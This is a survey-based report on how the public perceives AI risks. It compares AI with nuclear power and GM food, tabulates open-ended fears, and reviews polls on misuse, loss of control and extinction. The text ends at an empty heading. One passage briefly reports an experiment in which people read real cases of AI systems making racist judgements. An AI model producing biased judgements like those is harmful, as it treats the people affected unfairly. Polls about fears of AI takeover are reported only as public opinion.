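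The workers rated each threat's overall risk, then nine of its qualities. The dread score combined how uncontrollable, terrifying, fatal and involuntary the threat was with how many people it exposed. The unknown score combined how new the threat was, how delayed its effects were, how little workers knew about the risk, and how little experts knew about it.

| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
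|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had by far the highest unknown score. When Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by their patterns of answers, it ranked first on that score in every group, including one in which 78% worked in IT. It ranked only fourth of seven on dread. The researchers place it in the "high-dread" part of their map, but its dread score of 4.39 is not far above the middle of the scale.

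Workers may have rated generative AI a low risk overall partly because of the questionnaire's wording. Malware and theft are harmful by definition, whereas the questionnaire described generative AI as a tool that creates original content and gave ChatGPT as an example. Workers also disagreed more about the risk of AI than about any other threat on the list, possibly because some were thinking of a writing aid and others of fake videos.

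Workers who dreaded generative AI more also thought it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the strongest for any of the seven threats. How unfamiliar they found it had almost no relation to how risky they thought it was (−0.05), even though unfamiliarity is the quality that most sets AI apart from other digital threats. Unfamiliar hazards did not seem riskier in the American ratings from 2013 either.

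People's views of AI's risks and opportunities also correlate with how likely they are to use it. Schwesig, Brich and colleagues (2023) predicted and found this in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?*, which reports two online experiments with 246 and 495 people, the larger group representative in age and gender. Although the studies were experiments, this finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether people avoid AI because it seems risky or think it risky because they have never used it. Willingness also depended significantly on whether the AI was for medicine, transport, media or psychology.

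### Nuclear power, modified food and nanotechnology

Carbone and colleagues compared AI only with other digital threats, so a comparison with older technologies has to combine ratings from separate studies. Some qualities have no ratings and have to be inferred. In this table, "rated" means that people in some study judged the quality or something close to it, and "inferred" means that the entry is based on how the technology works or how people encounter it.

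| | AI | Nuclear power | Genetically modified food | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary? | Inferred: people choose to use a chatbot, but not to have an employer screen them with AI | Rated: no | Inferred: only where labels let shoppers avoid it | Inferred: seldom, since buyers may not know a product contains it |
| Familiar? | Rated: less than six other digital threats | Rated: little in 1978, much more by 2013 | Rated: little, going by "DNA technology" in the 1980s | Inferred: little |
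| Visible benefit? | Rated: high for diagnosis, very low for life-and-death decisions | Inferred: modest, since electricity is the same from any source | Inferred: more for farmers than for shoppers | Inferred: little, because it is hidden inside products |
| Catastrophic? | Rated: people think it unlikely that AI will destroy humanity | Rated: extremely | Inferred: slow or spreading harm more than one disaster | Inferred: slow or spreading harm more than one disaster |
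| Controllable? | Rated: people lean towards expecting humans to lose control | Rated: no | Inferred: less so once modified plants spread | Inferred: less so once particles escape |

Different people rated AI and nuclear power on different scales, decades apart, so any comparison between the two is an inference, even where both have a rating. The nanotechnology entries are the weakest because all five are inferred.

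The course notes for Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, adapted from Slovic's older research, use nuclear power to illustrate dread risk and genetically engineered food to illustrate unknown risk. On the Italian ratings, AI is closer to genetically engineered food, because people found it more strange than terrifying. But that survey asked about "generative AI", meaning chatbots and image generators. A survey about AI in weapons or power grids might well put it nearer to nuclear power.

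People choose and control some uses of AI but not others. *Modelling Socio-Environmental Sensitivities* explains that people fear car crashes less than nuclear accidents because drivers feel in control, a crash kills few people, and the benefit of driving is obvious. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is like the driver. If her bank uses AI to turn down her loan, she is more like someone who lives near a reactor, exposed to a system that other people chose and run. Brauner and colleagues cite a British study from 2019 in which participants felt powerless over the development of AI and thought governments and companies were driving it. I expect that feeling to make AI seem less voluntary even to people who use it gladly.

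AI's benefits seem to be more visible than those of other risky technologies. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, a European Commission survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries, found that only 41% were optimistic about nanotechnology and 39% about nuclear energy. In a 2024 European survey, 55% took a positive view of AI. The surveys were 14 years apart, so the gap is only suggestive, but it makes sense that people would be more hopeful about something they can try for themselves.

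In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a data set that allows a direct comparison between AI and other hazards. It covers 1,004 sources of risk, including AI and nuclear energy. The researchers' own question was whether computer models of language can predict how risky people find things. A model that combined ordinary text with people's free associations predicted this about as well as the classic psychometric qualities did.

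### Many hazards under one name

People think of different things when they hear "AI", whereas most picture much the same thing when they hear "nuclear power". In the German study of 1,100 people, average risk ratings ran from −23 for AI that is humorous to +68 for AI that criminals misuse. A person's overall rating of "AI" therefore depends on which uses they think of, and a single point on a map of hazards leaves out most of what people believe.

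Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, studied attitudes to AI as a whole and to particular uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, 291 people, mostly young Europeans, gave AI as a whole an average of 3.9 for its value to society and 3.0 for its risk. Another 399 people in Britain and the United States rated 25 applications, from translation to assisted surgery, and the average rating for value was below 3. The difference may partly reflect the two groups' ages and countries, but people may also value AI in general more than particular uses such as targeted advertising.

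The results for particular applications look wrong, however. Chatbots for political propaganda had the highest value of all 25 (3.90) and the lowest risk (1.67), while medical applications were the riskiest. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that people may not understand what propaganda chatbots can do. A simpler explanation is that someone swapped the risk and value scores. Swapping them back would make propaganda chatbots the riskiest and least valuable application, and would make medical AI and translation valuable. That would also fit the German finding that people considered medical diagnosis the most useful application on the list. The swap is only a suspicion, but the main result holds either way. The 25 applications formed six distinct clusters, and the riskier applications had less value (a correlation of −0.57).

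Castelo and Ward, in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), linked dread to the importance of a task's possible consequences and examined whether it widens political differences over AI. If dread depends on the stakes, people could dread an AI surgeon but not an AI that picks songs, even if both ran on similar software.

### A hazard that people can see as an agent

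The psychometric questionnaires were designed for hazards that have no intentions, such as nuclear reactors, but people sometimes see AI differently. Gabbiadini and colleagues describe an experiment by Shank and DeSanti in which participants read about real cases of AI systems behaving badly, such as making racist judgements. Participants held the AI morally responsible but not its programmers, and in some conditions they attributed intentions and even consciousness to it.

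The German participants were more sceptical. They tended to doubt that AI would be conscious within ten years (−11) or consider humans a threat (−12). But they expected it to make independent decisions that affect people's lives (+34), and they rated this as risky (+53).

If people do see AI as an agent, the old questions mean something different. A reactor is controllable if its operators can contain an accident, but controlling an agent also depends on whether it cooperates. Likewise, engineers could understand every part of an AI system and still not know what it will do next.

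The dread and unknown scores also leave out whether someone intends the harm. The Italian workers dreaded credential theft and generative AI about equally, yet they rated the overall risk of theft at 6.34 and of AI at only 3.94. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the gap, since AI was the less familiar of the two. All four threats with an overall risk score above 6 involve somebody who sets out to rob or deceive, and the statement that German respondents rated riskiest also involved criminals. Intent could explain the difference, but people may also have thought theft more likely or had more experience of it, and neither study can separate these explanations.

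### More familiar, but no less dreaded?

By April 2025, ChatGPT had been available for more than two years, and all the Italian workers used digital tools at work. Generative AI was still the least familiar threat on their list. Newness is only one of the four qualities in the unknown score, so a person can use a chatbot every day and still give it a high score, believing that its effects will take years to appear and that experts do not understand its risks.

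There is no good measurement of how dread has changed. Neither Brauner's team nor Carbone's has ratings from before 2023, and the Italian survey took place only once. The best evidence of a trend is about hope rather than dread, and comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. LINO's *Europeans strongly support science and technology* (2021) reports that 61% of EU citizens in 2021 expected AI to have a positive effect on their way of life over the next 20 years. By autumn 2024 the share with a positive view was 55%, according to Trust-IT Services' *The role of science communication in the EU*, and AI ranked near the bottom of a list that renewable energy led with 87%. Chance cannot explain a six-point fall in a survey this large. The 2024 sample was 34,207 people in 35 countries, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Breakthroughs in science & technology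 largely outweigh challenges, think most Europeans*.

Mass use may not have caused the fall, because news coverage changed at the same time. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis that found newspaper headlines about AI became more negative after ChatGPT's release. In their own data, people who felt readier to use AI saw slightly less risk in it (a correlation of −0.18), but this may be because enthusiasts are more likely to learn about AI.

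Nuclear power had become much more familiar to Americans by 2013, but they still dreaded it. AI is still unfamiliar, and people could continue to dread it once they are used to it, although the Italian evidence suggests that their dread is much more moderate to begin with.

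## What dangers do people name in their own words?

A survey that asks people to rate a fixed list of dangers can miss ones they would name themselves, so open questions are a useful check. The most detailed recent answers come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). In June 2025, 57% of US adults in a random sample of 5,023 rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that highly. In a randomly chosen half of the sample, all 1,515 people who had rated the risks high or very high then wrote down their main reason.

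Coders sorted the answers into categories and could put one answer into several. The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2025) give this breakdown:

| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share | Parts of the category |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence, laziness or less thinking 22%; harm to education and art 4%; people become less human 3%; loss of social connection 2%; less creativity 1% |
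| Information becomes less accurate | 18% | Hard to tell what is real 11%; misinformation 6%; AI mistakes 3% |
| Humans may not control AI | 17% | A takeover by AI 9%; a lack of control over it 8% |
| Use of AI for scams, hacking or other bad purposes | 11% | |
| Job loss | 9% | |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | AI is unproven 6%; companies 2%; the data used 1% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | Privacy and security 3%; safety 2% |
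| Unknown interaction with AI | 2% | |
| Harm to the environment | 2% | |
| Inequality | 2% | |
| General dislike of AI | 1% | |
| Other or unclear | 10% | Other 6%; unclear 4% |
| No answer | 16% | |

The parts of a category can add up to more than the whole, because an answer that fits two parts counts only once in the total. The margin of error is two to three points for the larger categories, so the second and third categories are too close to rank.

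The most common fear is that AI erodes human abilities and connections, which is a diffuse social harm. One woman in her thirties wrote that overcoming hardships is "essential to forming our character", and a schoolteacher worried that children would not develop curiosity and problem-solving skills. An AI product could do this kind of harm even if it worked perfectly, and a better one might do more.

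All these percentages are of people who rated the risks high. About 15% of all adults rated the risks high and mentioned erosion. The equivalent figures are 10% for control and 6% for bad purposes. The survey didn't ask this question of the 26% who rated the risks medium, although they may have had similar worries.

Earlier questions in the same survey may also have suggested some of the answers. Going by the order of the published questionnaire, respondents had already said how important it was to be able to tell AI-made pictures, video and text from human work, how much control they had over AI in their lives, and how concerned they were that people would become less able to do things on their own. These topics are very close to the three most common themes in the open answers. Erosion was also the most common reason (32%) among the 421 people in the other half of the sample who rated AI's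 *benefits* low and explained why, but they had answered the same earlier questions.

### A second survey with a different question

The polling company Civiqs found in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) that 65% of Americans did not trust AI to be safe and 19% did. It also asked members of its online panel, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" The question assumes that AI is unsafe, and Civiqs left out the few people who disagreed or seemed confused. An AI helped code the 4,565 answers, and staff reviewed the results. Unlike the coders in the other survey, they gave each answer only one category, for the concern the person expressed most strongly.

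People most often named inaccurate information (21%), followed by malicious use (14%), too little control and regulation (12%), and dependence and loss of critical thinking (11%).

The table below sorts both sets of answers into the kinds of danger defined at the start of this report. An answer goes in one of the first four rows only if its category makes it reasonably clear what would cause the harm.

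| | Pew Research Center: why the risks are high | Civiqs: how AI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | **11%**: bad purposes | **22%**: bad actors 14, deepfakes and identity fraud 8 |
| Accident | **3%**: AI mistakes | **21%**: mistakes, misinformation and false output |
| Loss of control | **9%**: AI taking over | **8%**: AI becoming autonomous |
| Diffuse social harm | **27–40%**: erosion 27, job loss 9, environment 2, inequality 2 | **23%**: dependence 11, jobs and the economy 9, environment 2, education and cheating 1 |
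| Not sorted | **Up to 42%**: hard to tell what is real 11, distrust 9, no control over AI 8, misinformation 6, safety and privacy 5, unknown interaction 2, general dislike 1 | **26%**: lack of control and regulation 12, privacy 7, bias 7 |

The first column has ranges because its categories overlap. The total for diffuse social harm would be 40% if nobody gave more than one of the reasons under it, and 27% if everyone who mentioned jobs, inequality or the environment also mentioned erosion. The table leaves out answers that coders marked as "other" or "unclear".

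The two surveys agree closely on takeover, job loss and the environment. They disagree most about accidents and dependence. The word "unsafe" in one question may make people think of a faulty product, while "risks for society" in the other directs their attention to society. Part of the gap also comes from how the surveys coded the answers. Civiqs put most answers about false information into one category, which it described as mainly about unintended errors. The other survey split such answers into three categories, only one of which was clearly about mistakes. If the 18% of its answers that mentioned inaccurate information all counted as accidents, the two surveys would nearly agree on accidents.

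Diffuse social harm is the largest of the four kinds of danger in the first survey. In the second, it is roughly level with misuse and accidents. Differences of a point or two mean little because sorting the answers takes judgment.

### Answers that resist sorting

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people, show why so many answers are hard to classify. A scammer who clones a voice is misusing AI. But someone who writes that it is getting hard to tell what is real doesn't say who is responsible, and may be thinking of criminals, careless users or the sheer number of artificial pictures. If everyone in the first survey who gave this answer or mentioned misinformation was thinking of deliberate deception, the share for misuse would rise from 11% to as much as 28%.

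The word "control" is just as ambiguous. Many of the Civiqs respondents who complained about a lack of control wanted governments to regulate AI companies, and one asked who was "monitoring the experts" who write the software. Pew Research Center illustrates its own control category with a man in his sixties who feared that society would be too slow to regulate. Both examples are about an industry being out of control rather than an AI system. Counting these answers as loss of control would raise the figures in the table from 9% to 17% and from 8% to 20%.

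People disagree about whether bias in AI is intentional. Some Civiqs respondents thought programmers were deliberately putting their politics into AI, while others blamed flawed training data. If a chatbot gave a slanted answer, the first group would see it as misuse and the second as an accident.

Neither survey has a category for an AI that wishes people harm, but some respondents clearly had such an AI in mind. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew Research Center, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that "a notable share" of open answers mentioned the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Many Civiqs respondents also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which a military computer tries to wipe out humanity. One predicted that "we will serve it, or it will get rid of us". A one-line answer seldom shows whether the writer imagines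 an AI that hates us or one with a badly chosen goal. Most fears of a hostile AI are presumably among the 8% or 9% of answers about takeover, but nobody has counted them separately.

People bring up more when they have longer to talk. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer hold 1,184 conversations of up to 12 questions each, beginning by asking what people would like to tell the heads of the biggest AI companies. One in five people raised long-term existential risk, and those who did came back to it nearly six times on average. Jobs came up in 29% of conversations, privacy in 21% and the environment in 12%. The most common topic, at 63%, was how useful AI is in everyday life.

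The 20% for existential risk is not comparable with the 8% or 9% for takeover. YouGov's category includes AI as a weapon, the interviewer's follow-up questions differed from person to person, and the participants had all agreed to talk with an AI, which people who loathe the technology would probably decline to do. Still, the difference suggests that some people who fear a catastrophe give another reason when they can name only one.

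The overall mood has changed little since the two written surveys. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center. Their reasons for concern may have changed, though.

### Which failures do people notice?

The accidents people describe in these surveys are mostly wrong answers from chatbots. Neither list has a category for a failed power grid or a driverless car that hits someone, though a few such answers may be among the 2% in the first survey that mentioned safety.

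A wrong answer can also have causes that its reader never sees, such as the developer's choice of training data. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, examined whether people think of such causes. They recruited 960 Americans through Prolific and tested 12 ways in which generative AI can fail:

- Four are visible in what the system produces: false statements presented as fact (called hallucinations), lapses of common sense, safety features that misfire, and replies that don't suit the request.
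- Four begin with the developer: improper collection or use of data, biased or poor-quality data, unclear information about what the system can do, and a failure to anticipate how people will use it.
- Four depend on how people use the system: malicious use, use where others expect human work, professional use without proper checking, and disputes over whether someone used AI at all.

Li and colleagues wrote two short scenarios for each type of failure, 24 in all, most of them about an invented chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one. In one scenario, the participant was cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and had asked Waso for recipes. Half of the participants read only the situation and wrote what could go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong (in this case, the recipe contained nuts) and judged how likely something similar was in real life. Everyone then described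 a possible consequence. Beforehand, eight specialists in responsible AI had checked whether the scenarios illustrated the intended failures. Four specialists saw each scenario, and for 21 of the 24, at least three of them agreed that it did.

When participants had to think of a failure themselves, they mentioned poor output in 27.8% of their answers and hallucinations in 26.7%. Together these visible accidents account for at most 54.5% of answers, since some answers may have included both. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, improper data collection, unclear information about a system's abilities, or uses the developer had not anticipated.

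In the individual scenarios, people often overlooked privacy leaks and stereotyping unless they had read an example. In one scenario, a bored user asks Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby. Among the roughly 20 people who read only that, the most common worry was wasted time, and fewer than a fifth mentioned a leak of personal information. Another 20 or so also read that Waso had replied with a real person's address, email and phone number, and ten of them named disclosure of personal information as a consequence. In another scenario, people who imagined using Waso to proofread an article about a female chief executive mostly expected trouble at work. Stereotyping was a common answer only among those who read that Waso had changed all her pronouns to "he". These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible.

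People sometimes missed the harm even then. When Waso reproduced long passages from a paywalled news article, the consequence people named most often was a loss of money. Fewer than a fifth mentioned the loss of copyright, which Li and colleagues considered the real-world harm.

The low rate for malicious use is weaker evidence because most of the scenarios cast the participant as the user, and as Li and colleagues point out, people may not readily imagine themselves as the villain. The scenario about a dinner for a friend with an allergy is also unlikely to bring fraud to mind. In the two large surveys, which didn't use such scenarios, 11% and 14% of people mentioned bad purposes or bad actors.

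Open answers are a poor guide to how likely people think a danger is, because the failures that came to mind most often were not the ones people thought most likely. Participants who read about a failure generally rated it more likely if it involved how people use AI. Everyone who read that students had let Waso write their essays thought this very likely in real life, while only one person thought so about a summary that came out as gibberish.

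What people feared also depended more on the situation than on the type of failure. Two scenarios involved a lapse of common sense. In one, Waso claimed that no African country begins with the letter K, and people worried about false beliefs and lost trust. In the other, the recipe with nuts, 17 of about 20 people foresaw bodily injury. If a questionnaire asks people to rate "AI mistakes", one respondent could be thinking of a wrong trivia answer and another of a serious injury.

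The wider public probably thinks about data more than this sample does. Of the participants, 93% used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults. The non-users raised improper data collection more often, and one objected that generative AI "is built on the theft of intellectual properties". Such concerns may be why they avoid the technology.

When participants explained their opinion of generative AI's impact, 11.6% mentioned environmental harm. Li and colleagues suggest that awareness of it may be growing, but the wording of the question may have prompted some of these answers, because it had just asked about the impact on "you, people around you, society, and the environment". In the two large surveys, whose questions did not mention the environment, only 2% brought it up.

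### Whom do people want to act?

Li and colleagues also asked who should deal with the potential harms, again without offering a list of options. Regulators and government bodies appeared in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, users in 11.6%, and the general public in 7.1%. Few people mentioned researchers or auditors. Many (29.5%) thought several groups should share the work.

Participants often gave AI companies, governments and users different jobs. They thought the companies should act because "They built it", and wanted governments to make sure that they did. They wanted both to deal with problems that start with the developer, such as improper data collection and missing safeguards. They also wanted governments to stop people from using AI to "steal, scam, cheat". They mainly expected users to check the system's output, although some participants pointed out that users would first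 need clearer information about its limits.

How people assign responsibility can depend on the question they are asked. Li and colleagues cite an online survey of US adults by Prabu David and others, in which people assigned significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations. That may be because the survey prompted respondents to consider individuals, whom they would not have thought of otherwise.

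### What the public added to experts' lists

In an earlier study, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), researchers tried to find out whether ordinary people would name harms that experts had missed. In June 2023, a sample of 1,000 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, income and region, voted on what should be done to make AI safe for the public. They saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred, and each statement got a score based on its wins and losses. Participants could also add their own statements. After moderation there were 136 statements, 92 written by staff and 44 by participants.

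The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants. The top one, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The second was a call for sufficient regulation (66), and the lowest of the 136 was a call to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild" (20). When the Collective Intelligence Project grouped the statements by subject, those about oversight, understanding and governance had the highest averages. Misuse ranked highest among specific risks.

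The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people were especially worried about relying too much on AI, and recommended testing for overreliance. Six participants discussed this with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their own way, and said she already saw herself "falling into that same trap". Much the same fear was the most common in the open answers in June 2025.

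The votes are weaker evidence for that conclusion. The winning statement combined overreliance with a wish to understand AI, so people may have chosen it for either reason. As a group, statements about AI's effects on thinking and creativity ranked only twelfth of 15. Some of the other winners were hard to vote against, such as the statement that AI should help people and not hurt them.

Experts had also already identified overreliance. OpenAI replied that it had discussed the risk in its published safety document for GPT-4, then its newest model. The participants changed the risk's priority. Particip-AI, a 2024 study by Jimin Mun and colleagues, came closer to adding something new. It had 295 people imagine future uses of AI and the harms and benefits of those uses. Their answers included a loss of trust in AI and in institutions, which Mun and colleagues saw as complementing the harms that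 experts had defined.

An exercise that invites people to add their own statements can still limit what they say. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Because nobody could vote for that statement, the results don't show how many people would have preferred it to every safeguard on the list.

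## Do people fear misuse by humans more than AI acting on its own?

Many of the fears people describe in open-ended answers could be about either a human or a machine, so those answers cannot show which worries people more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults published on September 30, 2026, compared the two directly. In it, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

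A 19-point lead is too large to be explained by chance. If shares p and q of a random sample of n people choose two rival answers, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is about 1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²)/n), which would be 5.6 points with only 1,000 people.

### Most people fear for human survival too

In the same poll, 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. This is compatible with the first result because the survival question measured how many people were concerned at all, while the earlier question measured which of two concerns was greater.

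At least half of the people who were more concerned about humans using AI also thought that AI could threaten human survival, and possibly all of them did. The other 47% of adults chose AI agents, gave no opinion or expected no harm. Even if all of them were concerned about survival, at least 26% of adults must have been concerned about survival and still more concerned about humans using AI.

The survival question also didn't specify how AI might threaten humanity. Someone who fears that people will use AI to make a biological weapon, for example, would be very concerned about survival and would also choose humans as the greater worry. Those answers are consistent, so the 73% doesn't measure how many people fear losing control of AI.

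Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Many more Americans do put that worry first, but a forced choice doesn't measure how much more any one person worries. The result would be the same if most of the 52% who chose it were almost equally worried about both.

### What were people choosing between?

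Both options mentioned harm to humanity, so this comparison is fairer than the 2018 list of governance challenges, where some items described far worse harm than others. People may still have pictured different amounts of harm. "Humans using AI" could make them think of fraud and fake videos, while "autonomous AI agents" could make them think of the end of the world. The human option also suggests an intent to do harm, which may bother people regardless of how much harm is done.

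"Humans" includes companies and governments as well as criminals, and many Americans distrust the people in charge of AI. In the September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% did not have much, and 3% had a lot. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 86% were concerned about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information. This distrust probably led some people to choose humans. Comparing the choices of people who trust the leaders with those of people who don't would test this.

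The other option, that an autonomous agent could harm humanity, is just as broad. The 33% who chose it include people who fear accidents, an AI they see as malicious, and an AI that nobody can stop, in unknown proportions.

Some dangers involve both human misuse and AI acting on its own. Fox News reported in spring 2026 that nearly two thirds of voters were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Commanders choose to deploy these weapons, but the weapons can select targets on their own. A voter who fears autonomous weapons most could reasonably give either answer.

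Some of the dangers people fear are neither misuse by humans nor AI acting on its own. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), is most concerned about the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the highway day and night. Those trucks would be autonomous, but they would be under control and doing what their owners bought them to do. The poll had no option for diffuse social harm, although this was the most common kind of fear when a random sample of Americans explained in their own words why they rated AI's risks high.

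### Separate ratings favour misuse as well

When people rate each danger separately, familiar kinds of misuse also worry them more than extinction does. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 US citizens from its opt-in panel in June 2025. The shares who were very concerned about each possible effect of AI were:

| Possible effect of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes spread | 63% |
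| People depend more on technology | 50% |
| Human creativity and drive diminish | 49% |
| People meet face to face less | 46% |
| The human race ends | 16% |

Deepfakes, which often involve someone who wants to deceive, came first. But three diffuse social harms that can occur without bad intent also came far ahead of extinction. The low figure for extinction may therefore have little to do with whether a human or a machine would be to blame. People could find extinction less likely than the other four, which are all already happening to some extent.

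Another YouGov survey, which asked about technology in general, had a similar result. In that survey, 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance, compared with 41% about the possibility that a technology will end the human race.

The best comparison from outside the United States is the German study by Brauner and colleagues. Participants thought criminal misuse and a loss of control were almost equally risky, but they were much surer that criminal misuse would happen.

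Americans may have chosen humans in the September poll for the same reason. The answer to "Which concerns you more?" depends on both how bad people think an outcome would be and how likely they think it is. Someone might think an AI takeover would be far worse than a wave of AI fraud and still worry more about fraud because it has already happened to her parents. Her answer could change quickly if she came to think a takeover was likely.

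### How many people fear losing control?

Poll results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, partly because of how the questions were worded. In Politico's September 2026 poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small chance or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

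| What people said | Share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% | 2026 | Ortutay and Sanders |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% | 2026 | Landymore |
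| They worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Over 50% | 2026 | CBS News |
| They are concerned about AI ending the human race | 43% | 2025 | YouGov |
| They are more concerned about autonomous AI agents than about humans using AI | 33% | 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | 27% | 2026 | Jain |
| They are almost certain that AI could destroy humanity | 17% | 2026 | Landymore |

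Some of this variation comes from differences in who counts as worried. The 67% and the 17% come from the same people's answers to the same question. Counting only those who were very concerned would likewise reduce the 73% to 38% and the 43% to 16%.

Question wording explains much or all of the remaining difference between polls. For example, a woman who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity is concerned about extinction. She might call that chance moderate or small, but she would not call extinction likely, and she may still worry more about scammers. A pollster could count her as worried or calm depending on the question, even though her opinion stays the same.

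The verbs matter too, because AI could "threaten" human survival without ending it, as nuclear weapons have for decades. People can therefore agree more easily with "threaten" than with "end", which may explain part of the 30-point difference between the 73% and the 43%. The two polls were also 15 months apart, but time alone is unlikely to explain the difference. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in 2026. For the public as a whole to reach 73%, everyone else would have to be far more worried than either group.

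A third possible explanation is how the pollsters reached people. YouGov uses an opt-in web panel, whereas live interviewers called random telephone numbers for the 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll, and some people may express more concern to an interviewer than in an online survey. Only a randomised experiment could separate the effect of the wording from the effects of other differences between the polls.

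The 80% at the top of the table differs in kind from the other figures because it measures what people think the government should do. A passenger can think aircraft inspections are extremely important without being afraid to fly. The word "control" is also as ambiguous here as in the open answers.

Only two rows in the table mention AI acting on its own. Most of the others are about extinction, whatever the cause. The phrase "act on their own to harm people" describes the cause more narrowly but includes much smaller harms, such as an AI agent injuring one person. On this evidence, more than half of Americans worry to some degree about AI acting on its own, and about a third worry about it more than about human misuse. Neither figure measures how many expect humanity to lose control of AI permanently.

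### Did the fear grow in 2026?

The September polls followed a run of alarming news. The Quinnipiac University Poll release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Landymore describes a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. The figures in Landymore's article come from a single poll, so they cannot show that fear rose after these events, though the word "now" in the headline suggests it did.

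The April 2025 and September 2026 releases from the Quinnipiac University Poll don't show a trend in these fears, because they don't give answers to the same question at different times. The April 2025 release covers jobs, schools, trust and fake political information, but neither human survival nor autonomous AI. The September 2026 release compares its figure for AI's effect on daily life with March's figure, but gives no earlier figure for human survival or for the choice between humans and AI agents.

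Several pollsters have asked more general questions more than once. The table shows results from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Gallup (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) alongside the September poll and YouGov's figures on extinction.

| Answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | April 2025: 44%; March 2026: 55% | September 2026: 53% |
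| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31% | 2026: 39% |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50% | June 2026: 52% |
| I am concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) | March 2025: 37% | June 2025: 43% |

Levels in different rows are not comparable. Gallup, for instance, lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did in 2026. People surveyed for the first row had to choose a side or give no opinion. The changes within each row are more informative.

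Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, according to the first two rows, and the change was largest among the young. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In the third row, however, nearly all the growth in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and concern has changed little since.

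The warnings of September 2026 can't explain any of this, because the rise in the first row had already happened by March and the figure then stayed about the same. The warnings may still have had an effect, since a person who had just become afraid of rogue AI agents might expect no change in her own daily life and give the same answer as before.

The last row is closer to the subject, but it ends in June 2025, and its six-point rise is only just larger than chance would be likely to produce. If the March sample was as large as the June one, each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the margin on the difference is about 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. And people who fear that AI will end the human race may be thinking of a human using it to do so.

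### Liberals became more worried, but conservatives did not

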